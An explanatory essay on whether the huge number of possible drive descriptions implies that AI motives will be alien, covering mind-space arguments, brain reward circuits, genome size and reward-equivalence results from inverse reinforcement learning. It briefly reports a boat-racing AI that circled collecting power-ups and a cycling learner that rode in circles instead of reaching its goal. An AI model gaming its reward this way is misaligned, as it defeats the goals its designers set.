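# How many motivational systems a short description of drives could specify, and whether the number matters for AI alignment

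## What the size argument claims

The size argument is an inference about what will motivate artificial intelligence, based on the number of possible motivational systems. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192, or about 10^2466, different descriptions. If a kilobyte is enough to state everything that a mind finds rewarding or punishing, then about that many such statements are possible, and humans embody very few of them. Some writers on AI conclude that an AI's motives will probably be alien, meaning that humans will neither share nor readily recognise them. Critics reply that the real number is far smaller, that counting possibilities gives no probabilities, or that training on human data narrows the range of outcomes.

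An alien motive is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a machine that liked sorting gravel by colour more than anything else might never harm anyone.

### Bits, drives and training

A bit is a choice between two options, usually written 0 or 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so there are 2^n strings of n bits. The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to describe it in a specified language. The language matters because the same content can be short in one and long in another.

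A drive is an unlearned tendency to find some kind of situation rewarding or punishing. The human liking for sweet food is an example. A drive description is the text or code that states all of a system's drives and their strengths. It specifies a motivational system, which is the full set of drives and the way the system weighs them against each other.

Suppose, for example, that a household robot has four drives: to keep its battery charged, to avoid damage, to explore new rooms and to please its owner. Each drive has a strength from 0 to 3, which takes two bits, so the whole description takes eight bits and has 2^8, or 256, possible forms. The string 11 10 00 11 specifies a robot with the strongest possible drives to charge its battery and please its owner, a slightly weaker drive to avoid damage, and no drive to explore. A person could list all 256 robots by hand. A fifth drive would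 raise the number to 1,024, and there would be too many possibilities for anyone to list long before the description reached a kilobyte.

In machine learning, the closest thing to a description of drives is usually a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. A large language model first learns to predict a large body of mostly human text during pretraining. Post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, then shapes how the model behaves. Nobody writes out a list of drives for such a model, and any motives it has come from training.

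The size argument matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because it affects what motives to expect from a system by default. A developer who expects a capable system to have roughly human motives will take fewer precautions than one who expects alien ones.

### From a space of minds to a very large number

The idea of a space of minds began as a proposal about classification. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop trying to divide things into those with minds and those without. He pointed to the differences between adults and infants, between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between identical computers running different programs. The space he described has many gaps and extremes, with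 thermostats near one extreme. He proposed to survey what different sorts of minds can do, and then to explain which mechanisms give them those abilities.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, lists fifteen distinctions from Sloman's paper, a few of which concern motivation. These include whether a system has motives about its own motives, and whether it can put off a goal or acts on it at once. Sloman was asking about the shape of the space, but the phrase "space of possible minds" is no longer tied to that question. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, uses it to cover extraterrestrial intelligence, biological minds that could have evolved but never did, and every way people might build AI.

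Size becomes central in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) described a map of possible minds on which all humans fill one tiny circle, all biological life fills a slightly larger one, and all other possible minds fill the rest. He drew the human circle so small because of how complex adaptations evolve. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only one organism in 1,024 has the working adaptation. Natural selection can therefore build complicated machinery only from genes that nearly every member of the species already carries. This is why people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. AI designs don't have this constraint, and Yudkowsky suggested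 that two of them might differ more than a person differs from a petunia.

His short essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) considers only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits or less. That limit allows about 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. The trillion bits are for a whole mind, whereas the kilobyte in the opening example is for drives alone, but the reasoning has the same form in both cases.

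The essay again shows humanity as a tiny dot on a diagram. The diagram's area stands for the variety of possible designs, which nobody measured. A reader who mistakes area for probability will conclude that the next design is almost certain to fall outside the dot.

Yudkowsky supported the petunia comparison with ATP synthase, an enzyme that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Phil Goetz, commenting under the essay, agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected this argument for it. He pointed out that English poems and English legal documents all use the word "the", yet nobody infers that *Hamlet* is closer to a restaurant menu than to a foreign play. His objection seems right, because two things can share their smallest parts and still differ greatly in what those parts make up. Shared enzymes are therefore little evidence of how similar two minds are.

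Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the idea its most formal treatment. He argued that if an accurate simulation of a brain would be a mind, then minds are programs. Every program is a string of bits, which is also a whole number, so each mind has its own number, although not every number encodes a mind. To show that infinitely many minds are possible, he took a mind with a favourite number N and made a copy whose favourite number is N+1, then another with N+2, and so on. He also proposed measuring how complex a design is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string. He contrasted this infinite set with the human minds that have ever existed, about 100 billion by his figure, and called the differences among them trivial. The paper closes with the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such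 minds in charge of humanity.

His proof works, but it relies on trivial differences between minds. Two minds that differ only in their favourite number count as two, though neither would find the other alien. Another of his constructions yields infinitely many minds that differ only in speed, each pausing longer than the last after every step of computation. An infinite list also makes "most" hard to interpret, since there is no finite total to take a fraction of. A limit on description length, such as Yudkowsky's trillion bits, solves that problem but still counts minds with different favourite numbers as distinct.

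### The argument in numbered steps

Applied to drives and written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A drive description of n bits has about 2^n possible forms.
2. Most of these forms specify different motives.
3. Most of those motives are alien.
4. An AI's drives will be like a draw from this set.
5. So an AI's motives will probably be alien.

Only the opening premise is pure arithmetic. The claim that most forms specify different motives depends on the code, because a wasteful code can have an enormous number of strings but very few differences that matter, as Yampolskiy's favourite numbers suggest. The claim that most motives are alien depends on what humans would recognise, which is a fact about humans as much as about the set. The claim about a draw could not be established by counting, because it concerns how AI systems come into being.

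The word "draw" also leaves open how likely each description is. The principle of indifference treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known to favour one over another. If every description is equally likely, the fraction of alien descriptions is the probability of an alien AI. If some descriptions are much likelier than others, the fraction and the probability can differ widely.

### Three conclusions that people run together

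People use the size of mind-space, the set of all possible minds, to support three different conclusions. The first is that not all minds share a certain trait. The second is that a mind with a certain trait could exist. The third is that the next AI somebody builds will probably be alien.

The robots show how a claim about every system differs from a claim that some system is possible. It is false that every robot in the set wants to please its owner, because 64 of the 256 drive descriptions give that drive a strength of zero, and even one such description would be enough to disprove the claim. A robot could care only about exploring, since the string 00 00 11 00 describes one that does. Neither answer requires any knowledge of robot factories.

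The probability that the next robot will be indifferent to its owner depends on how the factory chooses among the 256 possible robots, 64 of which are indifferent. If the factory sets each bit by tossing a coin, the probability is one quarter. If it always sets the owner drive to 3 because it wants to sell robots, the probability is zero, even though the set of possible robots is the same.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay argues against claims about all minds and for claims that some possible mind has a given trait. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, he wrote, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one such mind exists has the same number of chances to be true. He concluded that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do it. He did not estimate what the next AI will want,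 and ended by directing readers to the makeup of a particular mind and what it causes. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, is also a claim about what is possible.

Even denying that all minds share a trait takes more than a large number of possible minds. Another commenter on the essay offered the counterexample that no mind of a trillion bits can work out, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. This generalisation holds however many minds there are, because a theorem rules out exceptions. The word "chances" makes the minds sound like separate lottery tickets. The commenter thought this was fair when a trait corresponds to a particular bit in the specification, as indifference to the owner very nearly does in the robot, but not when a trait arises from the workings of the whole.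 Yudkowsky had left some room for this, since his own claim was about almost any logically consistent property.

A later reference entry, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, repeats the reasoning with a billion binary design choices in place of a trillion bits. It adds that we can still ask what *most* designs are like. A claim about most designs is stronger than a claim about one, but it still falls short of a forecast, for the reason the robot factories illustrate. The entry also treats the wide space as grounds for hope, because it gives engineers more designs to choose from. If minds usually have some trait that people dislike, a designer may be able to find an unusual mind that lacks it.

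A single word can turn the size argument into a forecast. The wiki entry *Mind Design Space* on the Alignment Forum, last updated in 2009, says that human emotions and senses are products of the environment in which humans evolved, and that nobody should expect to find them in "a random alien or AI". The point about evolution supports denying that every mind must have these traits, since a trait with a local cause need not appear everywhere. The word "random" adds the assumption that the AI is a random draw from the space of possible minds. An AI that a company designs, trains and tests is not obviously random in this sense, and the entry gives no reason to treat it as if it were.

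Yudkowsky's own draft chapter gives a reason to doubt the size argument. He noted that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will compute, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer who promises that a bridge will hold thirty tons does not need to predict how arbitrary structures behave. People choosing a design do not pick one at random, however many alternatives there are.

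But the same chapter also offers the best support for treating an AI's motives as a random draw. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would build AI by gradually accumulating algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding how the combined system operates. They would then not be choosing its motives deliberately. This is a serious worry, and it counts against any confidence that the motives will be the intended ones, but it does not make every description equally likely. A process that involves no understanding can still strongly favour some outcomes. Natural selection is one example, since by Yudkowsky's account it kept all of humanity within one small dot in the space of possible minds. The forecast therefore needs a further premise about which motives the actual process favours and how strongly.

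Testing the argument requires specifying what a drive description contains and how long it is, counting the distinct motivational systems, and removing those that no capable mind would have. The remaining systems then need probabilities, which experiments on neural networks can help to check. The next steps are to assess the effect of training on human data and whether an alien motive would be dangerous.

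## Deciding what a drive description contains and how long it is

To interpret the figure 2^n, we need to know what the n bits describe. They could describe a system's drives alone, the drives together with the learning algorithm that responds to them, or a finished mind with everything it has learned. In the household robot example, the strengths of a robot's four drives take eight bits. Suppose its learning program takes another 80,000 bits, and a year of learning leaves it with a million connection strengths of 16 bits each. There are then 2^8 possible sets of drives and 2^16,000,000 possible finished networks.

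Only bits that can differ between robots increase the number of possible descriptions. If every robot leaves the factory with the same learning program, including that program makes each description 80,000 bits longer, but there are still only 256 possible descriptions.

Eight bits can specify a robot's drives only because the factory's software already defines them. Two of the bits set how much pleasing the owner counts, but separate code has to detect that the owner is pleased. A complete drive description therefore includes a definition of each rewarding or punishing situation, a strength for each, and a rule for combining them, such as whether a low battery overrides the other drives. The 256 robots differ only in the strengths. To make one of them enjoy sorting gravel by colour, an engineer would have to write code to detect that activity, which takes far more than two bits.

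The size argument is easiest to test when n covers the drives in this fuller sense and the learning program stays fixed. The result is a count of initial minds, meaning learning systems that have their drives but no experience yet.

### From initial minds to adult ones

Suppose two robots have the same drive description, 11 10 00 11, which gives them strong drives to charge their batteries and please their owners. One lives with a family that smiles when toys go back in their box. The other lives in a workshop, where the owner smiles when someone hands her the right spanner. After a year, one robot searches the floor for toys and the other keeps track of spanners, though the drive description mentions neither. If ten such yes-or-no facts about a household each shape a lasting preference, one drive description can produce adult robots with 1,024 different sets of preferences.

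Learning can also make different robots more alike. A robot with no drive to explore may discover that wandering leads it to spare sockets, and end up exploring about as much as a robot that likes exploring for its own sake. So the number of adult minds can be smaller or larger than the number of initial ones.

Songbirds are a real example. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads Convergent Research, describes how a young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises it thousands of times. Some of the young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the remembered one. The bird inherits the drive to match its tutor but learns the song from that tutor, so a bird with the same drive and a different tutor will try to sing a different song.

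A drive can also become harmful when the environment changes. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, gives the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day. The plants they eat grow according to temperature, so climate change has caused a mismatch between the migration and the plants' growth. The human appetite for calorie-dense food causes similar problems where processed sugar is cheap.

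Still, some outcomes hardly depend on upbringing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Inner alignment in the brain* that innate reward signals influence learned goals without determining them. But he also points out that almost everyone learns language, which he thinks requires an innate mechanism that flags the sound of human speech. A drive description can make some adult traits nearly certain and leave others to the environment, and we can't tell which from its length.

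### The learning and steering subsystems

Humans are the obvious case to measure, because they are generally intelligent and have innate drives. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. In his view, it produces nothing useful at first and acquires its skills and knowledge during life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits develop largely under genetic control. It runs innate reactions and sends the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to those signals. If he is right, the human drive description is in the steering subsystem.

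This makes abstract motives puzzling, because people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, yet no inherited circuit could contain the concept of a colleague. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Marblestone about this in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and Marblestone explained Byrnes's solution using the example of spiders.

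The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, the superior colliculus, which can trigger a flinch when something small and dark moves fast toward the body. Neurons in the learning subsystem learn to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. These neurons receive input from everything the person has learned, so they come to respond to the word "spider" as well as to the animal. Byrnes calls such predictors Thought Assessors and suggests that the brain has hundreds to thousands of them.

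If this is how the brain works, a drive description can be short, because it needs to specify only a rough detector and learning supplies the rest. For example, the innate face detector in the human superior colliculus seems to respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, an arrangement found in faces.

The main anatomical evidence for the division comes from counts of cell types. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 locations in mouse brains. They kept splitting the cells into smaller groups as long as at least three marker genes separated one group from another. This gave 4,998 groups, 97% of them types of neuron. The midbrain had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are parts of the brainstem. A second atlas,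 *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), sorted about four million mouse cells into 5,322 groups and likewise found more neuron types in the lower part of the brain than the upper.

Chen and Macosko, who also worked on the 2023 study with Langlieb, explain the pattern by proposing that a larger cortex contains more copies of much the same cells, whereas a larger steering subsystem contains more kinds of cell. Marblestone suggests that innate reactions would need special cells because two neurons that must connect without learning need surface molecules that let them recognise each other. Neurons with different surface molecules are different cell types.

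The counts are better evidence for the division than for any particular number of drives. Many of the cell types may have nothing to do with reward, because the brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, and swallowing alone requires precisely timing dozens of muscles. The data also come from mice. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the subsystems and helping during the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

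Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. They also cite human cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These results link specific feelings to the steering subsystem, though they don't show that every motive begins there.

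Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to deny that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right and the cortex contains some innate preferences, a description of human drives has to be longer than a description of the steering subsystem alone.

### An upper bound from the genome

Innate drives have to develop from the genome, whatever part of the brain holds them, so the genome's size limits how much information it can supply about them. *On the length, weight and GC content of the human genome* (Piovesan, Pelleri and colleagues, 2019) gives the genome's length as 6.27 billion base pairs in men and 6.37 billion in women. Those figures count two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Because the two sets are nearly the same, the usual figure counts only one, which is about 3.1 billion base pairs.

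Each position holds one of four letters, so it can carry at most log2(4) = 2 bits. *DNA storage* shows that it carries the full two bits only if all four letters are equally likely. The genome's 3.1 billion positions can therefore hold at most 3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is roughly its size as a text file with one byte per letter.

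The actual information content is lower because DNA contains repetition. *Sequence space coverage, entropy of genomes* used a compression algorithm to estimate the information per letter, and found less in the whole genome than in the stretches that code for proteins. A letter can carry at most two bits, so the whole genome must average less than that.

Most of what is left has little to do with drives. The same 25,000 or so genes also have to produce the liver, the skeleton and the rest of the body. Marblestone notes that humans share many genes with yeast because so much of the genome goes into making a working cell that can get energy, recycle waste and replicate. The cortex needs little description for its size because its structure repeats, just as the code for an eight-layer neural network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. He adds that only a tiny number of genes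 separate humans from chimpanzees, and that these have to account for changes to both the cortex and social instincts. When Patel asked how many megabases the steering subsystem takes, Marblestone said he didn't know.

This upper bound applies to a description written in DNA. Genes work through chemistry, so a short stretch of DNA can specify a protein whose shape makes two cells stick together. A programmer who wanted the same effect would also have to write code for what the chemistry does. The same drives could therefore take more bits in Python than in DNA, although the available estimates of the code's length are still far below 775 megabytes.

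### Estimates in lines of code

In *Book review*, on Gareth Leng's book about the hypothalamus, Byrnes estimates with low confidence that reasonably complete pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would run to perhaps a few thousand lines. Pseudocode is an informal outline of a program, written for people to read. His rough guesses for the whole human reward function have been thousands of lines on one occasion and tens of thousands on another.

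Marblestone compared the brain's reward functions to "a lot of Python code" but gave no length. Patel suggested that each reward function might take one line and that there might be a thousand of them. Marblestone answered "Yes" and explained why such a design would be compact, which is more agreement with the idea than an estimate of his own.

Quintin Pope, one of the developers of shard theory, has described the inherited reward circuits as very simple, but without giving a line count. Shard theory holds that people's values form during life, as rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell also favours simple drives, yet he called Byrnes's figure of thousands of lines reasonable, so the two camps may be closer on line count than they sound.

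Byrnes and Cannell often disagree about whether a motive is innate. Byrnes thinks people have an inborn drive for social status. Cannell thinks children learn to seek status because they have a general drive to control their surroundings, which include other people's opinions. If Cannell is right, the drive description doesn't need a separate entry for status.

Converting lines to bits requires an assumption about how much a line contains. *Book review* gives a short sample of pseudocode, in which one instruction increases the reward for eating when the animal is about to starve. The sample's lines average about 23 characters, and a character usually takes eight bits to store, so a line takes roughly 200 bits as typed. Numbers would take fewer bits than descriptive names. If every condition and action came from a numbered list of about a thousand items, ten bits would identify each item,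 and a line with one condition and one action would take 20 bits.

| Estimate | Lines | At 20 bits per line | At 200 bits per line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pope: "very simple" (the line count is only an illustration) | 100 | 2,000 bits (250 bytes) | 20,000 bits (2.5 kB) |
| Patel's suggestion to Marblestone | 1,000 | 20,000 bits (2.5 kB) | 200,000 bits (25 kB) |
| Byrnes in *Book review*: "a few thousand", hypothalamus only | 3,000 | 60,000 bits (7.5 kB) | 600,000 bits (75 kB) |
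| Byrnes: "tens of thousands", all reward circuits | 30,000 | 600,000 bits (75 kB) | 6,000,000 bits (750 kB) |

The results range from 2,000 to six million bits, and all of them could be too low because they leave out code that the descriptions depend on. A line that begins "if about to starve" depends on other code that uses hormones and blood sugar to determine whether the animal is starving. The numbered list similarly needs definitions for its thousand items. If each line depended on ten uncounted lines, every figure in the table would need to be about ten times larger.

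The kilobyte in the opening example is near the bottom of this range. It holds about 41 lines as typed, or 410 in the compact form. Even the smallest entry, 2,000 bits, is large enough for the size argument. There are about 10^602 strings of that length, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. No plausible correction to the line counts would leave few enough strings for people to list.

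The length matters more to anyone who wants to copy human drives into a machine. Byrnes argues that a simple solution is little use while nobody knows what it is, in reply to the hope that researchers could find simple drives without too much trial and error. He has a point, since blindly searching 10^602 candidates is as hopeless as searching far more. But experiments on brains and AI systems could narrow the search, and a shorter description would then leave less to work out.

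### What corresponds to a drive description in an AI

A hand-written reward function can be very short. The chess program AlphaZero receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which takes a line or two of code once the rules of chess are coded. Programmers can also write drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes puts these drives in a separate category.

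As with the robots, a reward function does not specify what the system will learn to do. Chen and Macosko mention an AI trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups, because this scored more than winning the race.

The idea of a separate slot for drives comes from model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns a model of its world, uses it to predict where different plans would lead, and chooses plans it expects to score well. The scoring rule is a separate piece of code. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the human brain uses a variation of this design, and that programmers who build a brain-like AI will have a "reward function slot" to fill with whatever they like. They could swap one reward function for another without changing the learning algorithm, as a count of initial minds assumes.

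Filling the slot does not guarantee useful motives. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

Yann LeCun's proposal for a brain-inspired AI has a similar component, the Intrinsic Cost module, which plays roughly the part of innate drives, according to *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. That critique criticizes the proposal for never specifying what the module should contain.

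Large language models do not fit this account well. After pretraining, a model produces the kind of text it has learned to predict. This imitation involves no reward for reaching a goal, and Byrnes credits it with most of what language models can do.

Reinforcement learning in post-training does use a reward. For example, the training process may strengthen every step of an answer that solves a maths problem or passes a software test. But by then the model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the reward isn't shaping a mind that has drives but no experience. The reward also stops when training ends, whereas the human steering subsystem keeps sending rewards throughout life.

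How much the slot for drives matters therefore depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from brain-like systems. In Asterisk, Marblestone says that many AI researchers expect sufficiently large language models to achieve it, and grants that if they are right, Byrnes's account of the brain would have little to offer AI safety. A hybrid is also possible, such as a language model that keeps learning from rewards while it works. It would have a slot for drives, but it would start with what the language model had already learned.

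In post-training, the reward often comes from another neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters would take 16 billion bits to describe, more than twice the upper bound for the human genome. The human judgements used to train it might fit in a much smaller file, so the length of the description depends on whether one counts the trained network or the recipe for producing it.

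Developers can also write a document describing the character they want a model to have. A 10,000-word document has about 60,000 characters, or 480,000 bits, which is within the range of estimates for human drives. But the two lengths aren't really comparable, since words like "honest" and "considerate" take up little space only because the reader already knows English and a good deal about people. The document also states what the developers intend, and training may not produce a model that matches it.

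For a language model, the most useful counterpart to a drive description is probably the change that post-training makes to the pretrained model. This change can be a very long list of altered parameters, even though post-training adds few bits of information compared with pretraining. The starting point also differs, because a pretrained model with no changes still writes like a person, while a robot whose eight bits are all zero has no drives.

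## Counting the distinct motivational systems

There are 2^n strings of exactly n bits and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of n bits or fewer, counting the empty string. For three bits, the totals are 8 and 15. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses the larger total as an upper bound on the number of shortest programs up to a given length. The same bound applies to drives because, within one language, a string describes at most one motivational system. No language can therefore describe more than 2^(n+1) − 1 systems in n bits or fewer.

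Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, considers a program that claims to compress every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. Such a program cannot work because there are far fewer short files than long ones, so some long files would share a compressed version and the program could not restore them all. Similarly, a language can give one motivational system a shorter description only by using up a short string that could have described another.

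If the code is wasteful, the number of distinct systems can be far below this ceiling. For example, a 100-bit comment in a drive description can be written in 2^100 ways, none of which changes a drive. Duplicates are also hard to find when the descriptions are programs. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can check every program for a given non-trivial property of its behaviour, such as being a mind. The theorem also rules out a general test of whether two programs behave alike, so an exact count requires a much simpler description language.

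### A toy language with 20 drives

Suppose the robot factory builds a new model with 20 drives. Its software already has detectors for 1,024 situations, such as hearing laughter or seeing gravel sorted by colour. Each drive takes 16 bits: ten to choose the situation that triggers it, one to make it a reward or a punishment, and five to set a strength from 1 to 32. The description takes 20 × 16 = 320 bits, so there are 2^320, or about 2 × 10^96, possible descriptions. It is much shorter than any estimate for human drives, mainly because it leaves out the code for the detectors.

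The order of the list makes no difference, so a robot that enjoys laughter and dislikes loud noise is the same robot whichever drive comes first. Twenty drives can appear in 20! = 20 × 19 × … × 1 orders, which is about 2.4 × 10^18. Dividing the total by that number leaves about 9 × 10^77 robots, or roughly 10^78. The order takes up about 61 of the 320 bits, so a language without it could describe the same robots in about 259 bits.

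The division is slightly off for lists that contain the same drive twice, but only about three lists in a thousand do. About one list in six has two drives for the same trigger, and different lists of this kind can have the same net effect. For example, if one drive rewards laughter with a strength of 12 and another punishes it with a strength of 5, the net effect is the same as for strengths of 10 and 3. Merging the lists that have the same net effect would lower the count by less than a fifth, so it would still be about 10^78.

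The count grows more slowly when the order of the drives is ignored. Adding a twenty-first drive would multiply the number of strings by 65,536 but the number of different robots by only about 3,000. The count still grows roughly exponentially as long as the list of drives is short compared with the number of available triggers.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two robots with different lists of drives may still act alike. Most of what is known about this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. They cannot tell two reward functions apart this way if both lead to the same behaviour, so they have worked out exactly when this happens.

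The simplest case is multiplying every reward and punishment by the same positive number. Suppose one robot gets a reward of 10 for hearing laughter and a punishment of 4 for a loud bang, while another gets 20 and 8. Either robot will put up with two bangs, but not three, to hear one laugh. If all of the second robot's other rewards and punishments are also double the first's, the two robots rank every plan in the same order.

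In the toy language, this removes almost no descriptions. Halving every strength gives another valid description only when all 20 strengths are even, which is true of about one list in a million. Lists whose strengths share some other factor are even rarer.

Doubling all the strengths does change behaviour if the robot chooses partly at random. Under the common Boltzmann (softmax) rule, the robot is more likely to pick better options but not certain to. With the randomness at a standard setting, it picks the better of two options 73% of the time if their values differ by one unit. Doubling the strengths makes the difference two units and raises the figure to 88%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that scaling does not produce duplicates for systems that choose this way. An observer can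 use how often the robot errs to infer how much it prefers one option to the other, whereas the choices of a robot that never errs show only which option it prefers.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious kind of duplicate while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a system while it learns. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates their result with a bicycle that has to pass through a row of positions to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for arriving. If a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal to speed up learning, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back then earns 1 point each time, so the bicycle earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Similarly,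 in a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning system for cycling toward a goal without punishing it for cycling away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The designer can fix this by giving each position a number, called its potential, and rewarding the bicycle for the change in potential. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a move forward still gives a reward of 2, but a move back now gives −4. Going forward and then back gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added the extra rewards. The extra rewards on the way to the last position add up to 9 by any route, so they don't favor one route over another.

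Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The addition lowers the value of every action available in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition may change which behaviour is best.

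Shaping can produce many duplicates in the toy language if the triggers allow it. Suppose a robot starts and ends each day at a dock outside the kitchen, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The robot must then leave the kitchen as often as it enters, so a reward of 5 for entering has the same effect as a reward of 5 for leaving. If the 1,024 triggers consisted of entering and leaving 512 different places, the factory could write each of the 20 drives in two equivalent ways. The number of distinct robots would fall by a factor of about a million, from about 10^78 to a little under 10^72, which is still far too many to list.

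Shaping also makes it harder to separate a system's drives from its initial expectations. Many learning systems keep an estimate, which needs a starting value, of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding the potential to these starting values has the same effect on learning as giving the shaping rewards. For a broad range of ways to choose actions, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. A robot that is rewarded for getting closer to its dock may therefore act just like one that starts out expecting reward there. Counting every combination of drives and starting expectations would count some initial minds twice.

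### How strict the test of sameness should be

These results leave open what "the same behaviour" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two tests. Two reward functions pass the looser test if they have the same best policies (rules for what to do in each situation), and the stricter test if they rank all policies in the same order.

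For example, one robot might value laughter at 10, music at 6 and silence at 2, while another values laughter at 10, music at 2 and silence at 6. Both will go and listen if somebody is always laughing nearby, but if nobody is, the first will look for music and the second for a quiet room. Skalse and colleagues recommend caution about the looser test because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and the ranking of the other policies then matters.

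The looser test can give a far smaller count when the environment limits what a robot can do, because almost all differences in motives may then have no effect on behaviour. If each robot can bring about just one of the 1,024 situations before it switches off, it will choose the one with the highest reward. Apart from ties, the 10^78 robots then have only 1,024 possible best behaviours among them.

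A richer set of choices reveals the differences again. An experimenter could offer the robot a choice between music for certain and a 60% chance of laughter. Skalse and colleagues proved that choices among all possible gambles determine a reward function except for its scale, a restricted form of shaping and any rewards for events that can never happen.

It may also make sense to count nearly identical robots as one, since a strength of 17 hardly differs from 18. Skalse and Abate define a family of distances between reward functions, called STARC metrics, that ignore differences due only to scale, shaping or how rewards are spread over an action's possible outcomes. When the distance is small, a system that pursues the other's rewards can lose only a little by its own standard. A cruder method for the toy language is to sort the 32 strengths into four bands and treat strengths in the same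 band as equal, which leaves just under 10^60 robots. Ignoring strength altogether, so that robots differ only in their triggers and signs, leaves about 7 × 10^47.

Two motivational systems that are duplicates in one environment may not be in another. Suppose a toy box plays laughter or music, with equal probability, when a robot presses its button. One robot values the laughter at 10 and the music at 2, and another values both at 6. A press is worth 6 on average to each robot, so they will behave identically if the box is their only source of either sound. If somebody adjusts the box to play laughter nine times out of ten, the average value of a press rises to 9.2 for the first robot and stays at 6 for the second.

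Skalse and colleagues proved a strong version of this. For any reward function and any two environments in which some actions have different effects, a second reward function can lead to the same behaviour in the first environment while assigning any chosen values to those actions in the second. Their proof requires the reward to depend on how an action turns out, as it does with the toy box.

Some drives might also never operate. If a robot's home contains only 100 of the 1,024 situations, drives for the other 924 have no effect there, and someone watching the robots in that home could tell fewer than 10^58 of them apart. The remaining differences would appear only if the robots moved to a different home.

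Observing a system in several environments can reveal much that observing it in only one cannot. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if a system chooses partly at random, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can reveal its reward function up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who can put a system in any environment. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, so each extra decimal place requires about the same number of additional experiments. If two descriptions count as duplicates only when they produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, few are duplicates and the count stays close to 10^78.

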